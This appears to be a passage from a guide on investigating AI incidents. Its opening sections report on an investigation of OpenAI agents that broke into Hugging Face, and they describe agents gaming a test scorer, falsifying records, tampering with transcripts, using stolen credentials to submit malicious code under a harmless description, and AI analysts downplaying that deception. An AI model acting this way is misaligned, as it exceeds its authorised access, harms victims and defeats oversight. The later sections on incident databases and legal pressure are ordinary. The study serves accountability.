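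The extra transcripts changed the report considerably. Until the third visit, the investigators could not reconstruct the large joint projects on the board and did not know that agents had successfully falsified records. A report based on the earlier transcripts could have been honest about its limits and still missed one of the most important findings.

Other investigators could use the same test if they have a second record of the same events that the company did not select. Suppose a company gives a tribunal what it says is every conversation from one month in which its chatbot discussed suicide. The tribunal could collect 100 such conversations directly from users and check whether they are in the company's set. If only 30 are, the set is clearly incomplete, even if those users are not typical.

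The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent had seen a clock, for example on a web page. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one by one, and predicting each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly measured accuracy where estimating was easy. The largest error was about nine hours, enough to reverse the order of two events.

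### Relying on AI analysts

Three people could not read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often divided the work among further agents. This produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. The investigators describe the agents as "often-unreliable".

One analyst left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the write-up, that analyst suggested that the first might have made the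 behaviour sound too concerning.

Errors of that kind all make the agents look better, so they do not cancel out. A more awkward problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra said the team did not think the model had deceived them but could not confirm this. Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation".

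The weakness affects some findings much more than others. The number of messages comes mostly from searching for fixed patterns of text, which anyone with the data could repeat. The figure of 700 attackers depends on an AI model's judgment of what counts as taking part. A search for agents that considered alerting a human produced ten results, only three to six of them real, and nobody knows how many it missed. The search for falsified records missed at least one case the investigators already knew about, so 96 is a minimum. One search found that at least 20% of agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria found around 50%.

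Even so, if the investigators had refused to use AI, they could have read only a tiny fraction of the evidence. A better safeguard would be to have people label a random sample of transcripts and compare their labels with the model's. Investigators could also give the same transcripts to a model from a different developer and read the ones on which the two models disagree themselves.

Hugging Face had already used another developer's model, GLM-5.2, for its own investigation. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that commercial models refused to analyse its logs because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company chose a model it could run on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI switched off the relevant filters for them. Investigators who use the accused company's model may therefore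 need the company's permission to analyse the evidence as well as to obtain it.

### Comparing three accounts

Hugging Face, OpenAI and the METR team each published an account of the attack. When they agree, it matters whether they used different records.

Hugging Face's first disclosure, based on its own logs, described how the attacker got in and which kinds of data and credentials it reached, and identified the attacker as an autonomous system of AI agents. At that point, Hugging Face did not know which model was involved or who was running it. Its later forensic timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length, reconstructs about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face recovered many of the details from agent logs on an outside machine that the agents had taken over. An attacker can tamper with logs on a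 machine it controls, so it was important that Hugging Face could compare them with its own platform's logs.

OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies connected their investigations. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in an account that its agents had been using to store material on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. It had also found the same account, and the name of one of OpenAI's servers, in its own investigation. These matches are strong evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible, because the companies held separate records and had investigated separately until then, and because OpenAI had good reason to hope for a different answer.

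OpenAI and the outside team, Wijk and colleagues, both say that many agents already had their flags and were preoccupied with the scorer. Their agreement adds much less support because both were interpreting the same evidence. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and used the outside team's work in preparing its own report. The outside team did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

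Hugging Face reached a different conclusion about motive, inferring that the agents had broken in to steal the solutions to the test. The inference was reasonable, since the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a related test. But an agent looking for clues about the scorer might well open the same files. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers but not their full chains of thought, and it said that it was inferring the motive. The transcripts are better evidence of motive, although they also show that finding solutions or records of other runs was the main motive for a substantial minority.

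Hugging Face's timeline also refers to "the agent", while Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 agents. A victim's logs may show thousands of commands arriving through one machine without showing how many agents sent them.

Some claims come only from OpenAI. It says that an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27, a security alert led its staff to an earlier ExploitGym run that was using the software-installation system as a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI took the installation system offline on July 5 after an outage and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. These admissions are credible because they embarrass OpenAI, but no outsider has published a check of whether they are complete, or of who knew what when the tests resumed.

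### The case against investigations by invitation

Any judgment about responsibility depends heavily on those decisions by OpenAI's staff, but the agreed scope excluded them. Investigators can answer all seven of their questions well and still leave out the one that matters most to the victim. The report describes the agents' misconduct in great detail but contains almost nothing about the people who supervised them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may eventually produce sworn testimony on that subject.

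The investigators also lacked time to read and use much of the analysis from their searches on joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks. Some evidence emerged too late for them to follow up. After leaving OpenAI's offices, they added a story about an agent that had reluctantly agreed to sacrifice its own run, but they could not confirm whether the agent had gone through with the experiment.

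The investigators also could not question or test the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it prevented some useful experiments, such as giving the model an impossible task and an easy way to report that it was impossible, to see whether it would still cheat.

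Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions told agents to use only the intended weakness and that other approaches would fail. They do not quote the full text, so readers cannot judge how clear the instructions were.

A more serious objection is that the company can decline to invite the same people again. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, raises this objection to Anthropic's plan to bring in outside evaluators. Gyges argues that METR had too few staff and was not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. The article quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a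 research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks accountants' conflict-of-interest rules would probably force METR to withdraw.

Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. They acknowledged that this pressure had affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

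This unusually frank admission helps readers decide what to trust. The pressure is more likely to have influenced which findings the investigators emphasised than to have changed a count of messages. It is also a reason to discount the report's praise for OpenAI, including its claim that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". However, the investigators were probably not concerned only with pleasing their host, because they pressed OpenAI for more data when the first set proved inadequate and published the results of the test that exposed the problem.

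### Redactions and vetoes at Anthropic

A veto, unlike a redaction right, can stop publication altogether. But a broad redaction right can have some of the same effect, because it can remove the evidence for a published conclusion.

METR has worked with Anthropic under several versions of these terms. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, it saw the unredacted report and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. This gave the public an outside opinion on material they could not see.

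On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It also said that evaluators should have expertise and hold no shares in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team had six members, who received company equipment and workspace. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well as access.

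Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes noted that the company could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Ongoing access addresses one weakness of the OpenAI investigation, because evaluators already inside do not have to negotiate entry after something goes wrong. But it does little to reduce their dependence on the company's goodwill, and the six evaluators may find it harder to criticise staff they work alongside every day.

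Three weeks later, Anthropic used its redaction right on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

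That is a serious reason, and it may even be a safety reason if the alternative is to help every developer speed up. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain what it meant. Other experts would want to interpret such evidence for themselves, and without it they cannot check the reasoning behind METR's expert opinion.

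METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore at least see which conclusions to treat with more caution, which they couldn't do if Anthropic had removed the material secretly. METR could go further by giving an outsider a hash of the full text, in case the evidence ever becomes public.

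### The Cruise report

Companies more often hire a law firm to investigate them. On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response and the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the car. Cruise published the law firm's report in January 2024. Exponent found that the car's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Car data can establish this kind of specific technical cause well.

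The Quinn Emanuel lawyers concentrated on people, reviewing more than 200,000 documents, including emails and chat messages, and interviewing 88 employees and contractors. They found that Cruise staff who met regulators the day after the crash already knew about the dragging but mostly did not mention it. The staff had planned to let a video of the crash "speak for itself", but internet problems sometimes kept officials from seeing it clearly. Wijk and colleagues had no comparable documents or interviews from OpenAI and relied on what the agents wrote to one another.

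But Cruise was both Quinn Emanuel's client and the subject of its report. The firm sharply criticised Cruise's leadership and the company's "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. That conclusion was valuable to a company facing several government investigations, and outsiders could not read the 200,000 documents to check it.

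In November 2024 Cruise admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation into the crash. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding on intent, although a company may sign such an agreement partly to avoid a trial, and the admission does not show what individual employees intended.

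## Recording incidents in a public database

Few AI incidents get an investigation like the ones at OpenAI and Cruise. Most leave only a news story, a lawsuit or a court order. Public incident databases collect these records so that someone looking into a new incident can find similar earlier ones.

The engineer Sean McGregor began work on the best-known of these databases, the AI Incident Database, in late 2018. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. On November 8, 2026, the highest record number on its front page was 1814. The actual number of incidents may be slightly lower, because editors retire the numbers of duplicates. In June, eDiscovery Today, a blog about electronic evidence, found 6,330 source documents in the database, 403 of them about hazards that had not yet led to a specific event.

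*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules. Its governing principle is that the database records publicly documented allegations and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". A record therefore means that somebody publicly alleged harm and an editor found the allegation specific and well enough supported to include.

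### From a source to a record

One of the guide's examples is an emergency motion containing AI-generated legal errors, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a bankruptcy case on April 9, 2026.

An editor first enters a source about the event, such as a news article, as a "report". The report keeps the source's title, author, date and full text. Editors remove advertisements and menus but must not paraphrase or improve the text, because the report is the evidence. When several sources are available, they start with a primary document, such as a court filing or a regulator's notice, if ordinary readers can get and understand it.

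The editor then searches for an existing record by the names of the companies, system, place and court case. If a second newspaper covers the motion, or a judge later fines the firm, the editor adds the new document to the same record. This rule prevents a widely reported event from counting as 20 incidents.

If there is no existing record, the editor decides whether the event qualifies. It must be a specific event that caused harm or nearly did, as when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice. It must also pass a but-for test, which means that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The motion meets this test if the firm would not have made those errors without the AI system. If the firm had caught the errors in a private draft, there would normally be no incident, because the errors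 would not have burdened the court or the other parties.

A system can pass the test without malfunctioning or being the main cause of the harm. For example, a voice-cloning tool that works perfectly can pass because a scammer used it. Editors apply the test to published sources, without experiments or access to logs. For some events, nobody could apply it with confidence. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the test depends on what would have happened without the system, which may be impossible to know.

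The title has to describe the harm and indicate how firm the evidence is. Editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" when a claim comes from a lawsuit or a news story. They can state the event directly if the company has admitted it or if a court or regulator has formally found a violation. In August 2026, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed the record as "Sullivan & Cromwell Reportedly Filed Emergency Bankruptcy Motion Containing AI-Generated Legal Errors". The sample title in the October guide leaves out "reportedly". Readers have to check the attached documents to learn what justified the change.

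The editor also names the alleged developer, which built the system, and the alleged deployer, which used it. Sullivan & Cromwell would be the deployer. If no source identifies the software, the editor must not guess the developer from the law firm's client list or from which chatbots are popular. Private victims usually appear only as a group, such as "elderly scam victims".

Finally, the editor can add a short note about anything a later editor could not easily work out, such as the choice of date or a dispute over whether AI was involved. The publishing checklist does not require editors to contact the company. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors may have to reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection.

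### What an entry can prove

Two records in the same database can deserve very different levels of confidence. In Incident 1812, the parents of a North Carolina student allege in a lawsuit that Google's Gemini chatbot helped her plan suicide. The attached Reuters article is good evidence that the parents made this allegation, but establishing what Gemini wrote would require the conversations. In Incident 1576, a court sanctioned lawyers over citations that it had identified as AI-generated, so a judge had already examined the disputed material.

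Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a list devoted to court cases like the second one. It includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI, typically a citation to a case that does not exist. The list had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. The disputed text is in the court's file and a judge can look up the citation, so nobody needs the AI company's log to show that the citation is false. Proving that AI invented it can be harder, unless the lawyer admits using a chatbot. The list leaves out false citations that judges don't notice. Atherton's August roundup includes an Indian tribunal that reportedly relied on invented precedents in its own decision.

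The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository works more like the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes both as collections of hundreds of incidents, drawn mainly from news and trade media, that members of the public submit and editors review. AIAAIC also covers controversies, in which people may object to a system without evidence that it has harmed anyone, so it helps to check whether an entry describes an incident or a controversy.

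The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Software collects news articles from around the world and groups them into events. It labels each event as an incident or a hazard, and adds an AI-written summary and explanation of the label. In November 2026 the monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly 1,300 more than eight weeks earlier.

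The monitor counts many things that the AI Incident Database's editors normally exclude, so its total is not comparable with the database's. For example, the monitor lists as hazards a German official's forecast of 800,000 job losses over 15 years and Norway's restrictions on new data centres.

The automatic labels can also be wrong. In an entry about a police warning in Hyderabad, the summary describes hackers' use of AI as "resulting in significant financial fraud", but the entry is labelled a "hazard" on the grounds that no harm has occurred yet. The monitor's main advantage is breadth, since it picks up stories from countries such as Serbia and Bulgaria that English-speaking editors might never see.

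| Database | Usual source of an entry | Who assesses the source | What an entry shows at minimum | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News, lawsuits and official documents | Editors | Somebody publicly alleged harm | Record numbers up to 1814 (November 2026) |
| AIAAIC Repository | News and trade media | Editors | Somebody publicly reported an incident or controversy | Hundreds of incidents (2025) |
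| OECD monitor | News worldwide | Software | A news outlet published a story that the software linked to AI harm or risk | About 18,935 (November 2026) |
| Charlotin's list | Court decisions | A judge makes the finding and Charlotin selects the case | A court found or implied that someone relied on invented material | More than 500 (end of 2025) |

These are minimums, and the evidence behind an entry may be much better. For example, a record in the AI Incident Database with a court judgment attached is as strong as the judgment.

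### Why companies seldom contribute

Companies could supply the technical details that news stories lack, and the AI Incident Database has encouraged them to do so. Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database on March 10, 2025. Editors had tagged 163 reports, spread across 48 incidents, as responses. Only five met the database's definition of a response, which had to be official, proactive and from a developer or deployer. The others mostly recorded what victims, campaigners or legislators had done, or what a company had said when a journalist or regulator asked.

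Even the five official responses explained little. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within 24 hours of its release. Another was Google's admission, after Gemini drew racially diverse Nazis, that the model had produced historically inaccurate pictures. None of the companies appeared to have submitted these responses to the database themselves.

Companies may have officially responded to more than five incidents, because the editors began tagging responses in 2023 and did so inconsistently, and the database may not include every company statement. Companies have since published much more detailed accounts, such as OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in. But the study shows that the database had not become a place where companies explain their failures.

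Richards and colleagues also found that knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with tagged responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them involving deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of incidents with tagged responses. The way editors used the tag probably explains much of this difference. If nobody knows who made a deepfake, a "response" can only be something like a parents' campaign or a proposed law. The figures therefore reflect public reactions more than companies' willingness to explain themselves.

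McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes companies' reluctance mainly to legal liability. Someone who sues over a defective product has to prove a harm, and an incident report describes a harm and its causes. A claimant may be able to obtain such a report during discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit when the parties exchange evidence. An honest account that a company wrote to help engineers could therefore be used as evidence against the company.

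McGregor thinks the risk is growing. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other lawsuits awaiting the outcome. Many companies still collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, without describing them as records of harm. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn lessons from incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. This could make products safer, but outside investigators would still not see what went wrong.

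The liability explanation is plausible, and McGregor has discussed incident reporting with many organisations. But embarrassment, trade secrecy and the cost of writing reports could also explain why companies don't report incidents. If liability is the main reason, companies should contribute more reports when the law prevents claimants from using them in court. Researchers could test this by comparing places or industries with and without that protection.

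### Harm to workers

Because the databases rely heavily on news, they tend to miss harms that reporters find dull or can't easily see. Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events, and to under-represent harms inside private organisations. For example, a manager's scheduling software could make hundreds of people's lives harder without producing a news story.

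Harm to workers can be difficult to find even in a database that includes it. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched two databases for it. The OECD monitor's "workers" label returned 600 incidents in the United States between January 2023 and August 2024, but the label covered people who build AI systems as well as people whose jobs the systems might change. The monitor had marked 35% of the 600 as future threats, compared with 25% of its incidents overall.

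The AI Incident Database had no equivalent label. Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents it then contained and searched the articles for terms such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace". After reading the results, Ledford classified 57 incidents as harm or risk to workers that AI had already caused. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were. The search would have missed any incident whose articles used none of the terms.

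The OECD monitor's 600 incidents include predictions, which Ledford excluded from the other count, and the two searches covered different places and periods, so the tenfold difference does not show how much better the monitor covers workers. A policymaker who relied on the databases' own labels would get a poor picture of harm to workers. Ledford suspects that heavy coverage of events such as the Hollywood strikes makes entertainment workers too prominent.

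### Why more records do not mean more harm

Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harmful events a year, newspapers report 10% of them, and a database records half of those reports. The database gains 50 incidents that year. If newspapers report 20% the next year and nothing else changes, the database gains 100 incidents, twice as many for the same number of harmful events. Even if the number of harmful events had fallen to 800, the database would have gained 80 incidents, an apparent increase of 60%.

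Editors' interests can affect the count in the same way. Atherton's February 2026 roundup covered 108 new records, the May roundup 109, and the August roundup 148. At least 15 of the 148 concerned Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed reports of fake election videos there and then searched older local coverage. Without those 15 records, the increase from May to August would have been 24 instead of 39. The August batch also included old events, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. Atherton warned readers not to treat these clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. One person's research can noticeably affect the count because, according to eDiscovery Today, Atherton had made 825 submissions, more than five times as many as the next entry on the leaderboard.

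The recorded incidents also differ greatly in scale. A single record covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused many families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Two delivery robots that crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart have a record each, so counting records gives those crashes twice as much weight as the scandal.

The OECD also charts incidents as a percentage of all AI news events, which partly corrects for the growth in AI coverage. But the percentage can fall even when harm increases, as it would if harmful events doubled while other AI news tripled.

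Comparisons between companies have similar problems. Suppose one chatbot has 50 records and 500 million users, while another has 5 records and 10 million users. The first has more records, but the second has five times as many per user. Even the per-user comparison could be misleading, because reporters may pay closer attention to one company than to the other.

### Estimating what the databases miss

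Researchers can sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one database contains 200 incidents and another contains 150, with 60 in both. The second database has found 60 of the first one's 200 incidents, or 30%. If it has also found 30% of all incidents, its 150 incidents are 30% of the total, so the total is 500:

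*N* = (*n*₁ × *n*₂) ÷ *m* = (200 × 150) ÷ 60 = 500

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the databases and *m* is the number of incidents they share. Together they contain 290 different incidents, so by this estimate another 210 appear in neither.

This works only if an incident's presence in one database makes it no more likely to be in the other. That assumption fails if both databases rely on the same newspapers. Suppose there were 5,000 incidents and the newspapers reported 500. The first database recorded 40% of those 500, or 200, and the second independently recorded 30%, or 150. We would expect 12% of the 500, or 60, to appear in both. The formula again gives 500, but this is the number of incidents the newspapers reported. The answer would be the same if there had been 50,000 incidents and the newspapers still reported 500.

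The estimate could be too low even for reported incidents. If editors at both databases prefer the most famous cases, the overlap will be larger and the estimate smaller. Matching errors can make the estimate too high. If researchers miss 20 of the 60 shared incidents because the databases describe them differently, they will count an overlap of 40 and estimate a total of 750.

Some databases are not independent. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker uses language models to classify 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, according to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, so every incident in the tracker is also in the database. For these two, the overlap formula would estimate the total number of incidents as the size of the larger database, wrongly implying that it had missed none. Comparing the database with a list that did not depend on the press, such as complaints to a consumer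 agency, would be more informative, although the two lists might still favour some of the same cases.

### Using the records

The databases are useful for finding precedents. For example, a lawyer representing someone police arrested after a false facial recognition match could find records of similar cases in Maryland and Florida. The attached articles might lead the lawyer to court files, expert witnesses and other lawyers who have handled such cases. A single well-documented case can also disprove a company's claim that a certain kind of failure has never happened.

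Researchers can also look for patterns to investigate. Richards and colleagues found 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes, several of them with emergency vehicles. This pattern is a good reason to test how Tesla's driver-assistance system responds to a parked fire engine, but it does not show how often such crashes happen or whether rival systems are safer. To estimate a rate, researchers would need reasonably complete crash records and the distance driven with each system switched on. To measure a trend, they would also need a consistent collection method or a reliable way to correct for changes in it.

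The databases are also a poor basis for assigning blame. A company may have many records because it sells many products, and merging two names for the same company can raise its total at once. The AI Incident Database's pages for companies also list "related entities", but most of these just appear in the same records and may have no other connection with the company. An investigator trying to establish responsibility for an incident should start with the documents attached to the record and judge them by the same standard of proof as any other evidence.

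## Taking the company's reply, publishing and withstanding pressure

Editors of the AI Incident Database can publish a record without contacting the company, because they are reporting only that somebody made an allegation. A group that states in its own name that a chatbot gave dangerous advice should put the finding to the company first. This is fair and catches mistakes, because the company may hold the only record that proves the finding wrong. Human Rights Watch learned that the face recognition code in the Xinjiang police app was inactive only after Megvii checked its access logs. Asking for comment can also help in court, since English judges deciding whether a publisher acted responsibly have long considered whether it sought the claimant's comments.

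### Running a right of reply

Britain's rules for statutory public inquiries are a good model for the letter. An inquiry that plans to criticise someone must first send them a warning that states the criticism, the facts behind it and the evidence for those facts. A non-state group can likewise send the company each finding in nearly its final wording, with the product, the dates and the prompts, because an engineer would have nothing to check if the letter only asked for comment on "safety concerns".

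The group should not send the company everything it has. A conversation ID would let the company find the right log quickly, but it would also identify the user, so the user has to agree before the group sends it. A leaked document may contain wording that appears in only one employee's copy, which could reveal who leaked it, so describing the document is safer than attaching it.

Investigators should finish testing and copying before they send the letter, because the company may change things in response. Meta, for example, changed its chatbot rules after Reuters asked about them. Investigators should usually send a request to preserve logs even earlier.

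There is no standard deadline for a company's reply. A press officer can confirm a document in a day or two, but an engineer may need much longer to find a log and work out what a filter did. Ten working days is a reasonable starting point for technical findings, with an extension if the company names the record it is retrieving and says when it will have it. If a chatbot is still giving dangerous advice, the group should report the fault immediately and shorten the deadline. Open-ended exchanges can use up much of an investigation's time. Britain's Iraq war inquiry held its last public hearing in February 2011 and published its report in July 2016, and replies from the people it planned to criticise took up some of that time.

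The group should decide in advance how it will treat different replies.

| What the company sends | What the group should do |
|---|---|
| A record that shows an error | Correct the finding and say what changed it |
| A denial without a record | Publish the denial and ask for the record |
| Another explanation of the same evidence | Test it, and lower the finding's grade if it remains plausible |
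| A request to remove private or dangerous details | Judge each detail separately and mark any removal |
| A request to soften a conclusion | Refuse, unless the evidence supports the softer wording |

A company that comments on facts can still influence a report's conclusions. OpenAI's comments led METR's investigators to change the emphasis and tone of their report, and readers could not see what had changed. Publishing a list of the changes, with the old and new wording, would have solved most of that problem. A group that has not given the company a right to redact in exchange for access can also send it only the findings and supporting facts instead of the whole draft.

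If the company refuses to answer, the report should list the questions, the dates and the result, and distinguish "did not reply" from "declined to comment". The refusal should not change the grade of any finding.

### What the report should contain

A report should include enough detail for a hostile specialist to find its weakest point without the group's help. It should describe the method, including failed tests and discarded samples, and the terms on which anyone gave the group access. It should also name the funders and state what they paid, particularly if one of them competes with the accused company or is suing it.

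Each finding then needs its own entry. In an invented case, a group reports clear and convincing evidence that a chatbot told a user on March 4 to stop taking a prescribed drug. The entry says that the user downloaded the export while an investigator watched, and it gives the file's hash. It also says that the group withheld 12 lines about the user's illness, which an outside doctor read. The company declined to provide its log, so the entry notes this and explains that the log could show whether the user had edited an earlier prompt. If one member of the group thought the evidence met only the balance of probabilities, the entry gives that member's reasons.

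The group should date each correction, explain what was wrong and keep the old version available so that people who quoted it can see what changed. It should also send the correction to any court or regulator that received the original. It should take the same care with later statements as with its report. In *We will not be silenced* (2026), published by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), its head, Imran Ahmed, says that CCDH's research found Grok had generated three million sexualised images, without mentioning that the figure was an estimate from a sample.

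### Blocked accounts, lawsuits and subpoenas

Companies can stop some investigations without going to court. The Ad Observatory, a project at New York University, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them and its explanation for showing each one. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020. In August 2021 it disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others on the team, which also cut off their access to Facebook's research tools.

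Facebook said that the extension broke its rules against scraping, or automated data collection, and gathered information about people who had not agreed to it. It also cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American regulator. The privacy concern had a serious precedent in Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an app that far fewer people had installed. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect users' personal posts or information about their friends. Samuel Levine, a senior FTC official, wrote to Facebook that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. His letter makes Facebook's legal excuse look weak, though a company could still reasonably want to check such a tool before allowing it.

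X sued CCDH in July 2023 over its reports on hate speech and disinformation, accusing it of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). X argued that CCDH had broken X's terms of service and gained unauthorised access to non-public data through Brandwatch, a tool for analysing posts (Michigan Public, 2024).

X sought damages for lost advertising under contract law, which did not require it to prove that the reports were false, as a defamation claim would have. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, and other groups argued that companies should not be able to recover for damage to their reputation this way. On appeal, a brief published by EFF (2024), a digital rights group, argued that enforcing X's ban on scraping against journalists and researchers would discourage speech on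 matters of public interest. X has a legitimate interest in controlling access to its data, but a claim for the cost of a broken access rule is different from a claim for losses caused by advertisers' reactions to a report.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* describes a hearing at which one appeal judge questioned the claim for contract damages and another doubted that nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. CCDH has fared better than X so far, but it has had to pay for lawyers at both stages.

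A group can also receive a legal demand without being sued. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits during Elon Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small AI policy group, said a sheriff's deputy delivered one of the subpoenas to his home, and that it demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon of OpenAI replied that it was reasonable to ask who funded Encode and whether it had coordinated with Musk, because Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position. Encode denied that Musk had funded it.

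Kwon's explanation could justify questions about Musk, but it is a much weaker reason to demand messages about California's SB 53, which Calvin said the subpoena also covered. Critics saw the demands as an attempt to intimidate small organisations. The documents do not show OpenAI's motive, but even a proper subpoena can cost a small group a lot of money and frighten its sources.

Groups can prepare for this by disclosing their funders, which removes one reason to ask for private records. They can also limit what a subpoena can reach by keeping sources' names apart from interview notes and not collecting names the investigation does not need. These habits have to start early, because deleting records once a lawsuit seems likely may be illegal. Many American states, including California, have shield laws that help journalists protect sources, but these laws may not cover a tribunal or research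 group.

### Visas and deportation

On December 23, 2025, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred five people who work or had worked on online harms from entering the country. Fortune (2025) lists them as Ahmed; Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner; Clare Melford, a co-founder of the Global Disinformation Index; and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse.

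Rubio accused the five people of organising efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing opinions they opposed. Sarah Rogers, an under secretary of state, said the visa bans would "reinforce the red line" against foreign censorship of Americans, according to TRT World's *US imposes visa bans on five individuals accused of censoring ‘American viewpoints’* (2025). France and Germany condemned the bans as intimidation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025).

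The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which researchers had formed after the Ad Observatory dispute, sued over the policy behind the bans. James Boasberg, chief judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, suspended the policy on July 14, 2026, in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*. The government's lawyer had told him that the policy applied only to people who helped foreign governments censor Americans, and that someone who merely argued for content moderation had "nothing to fear".

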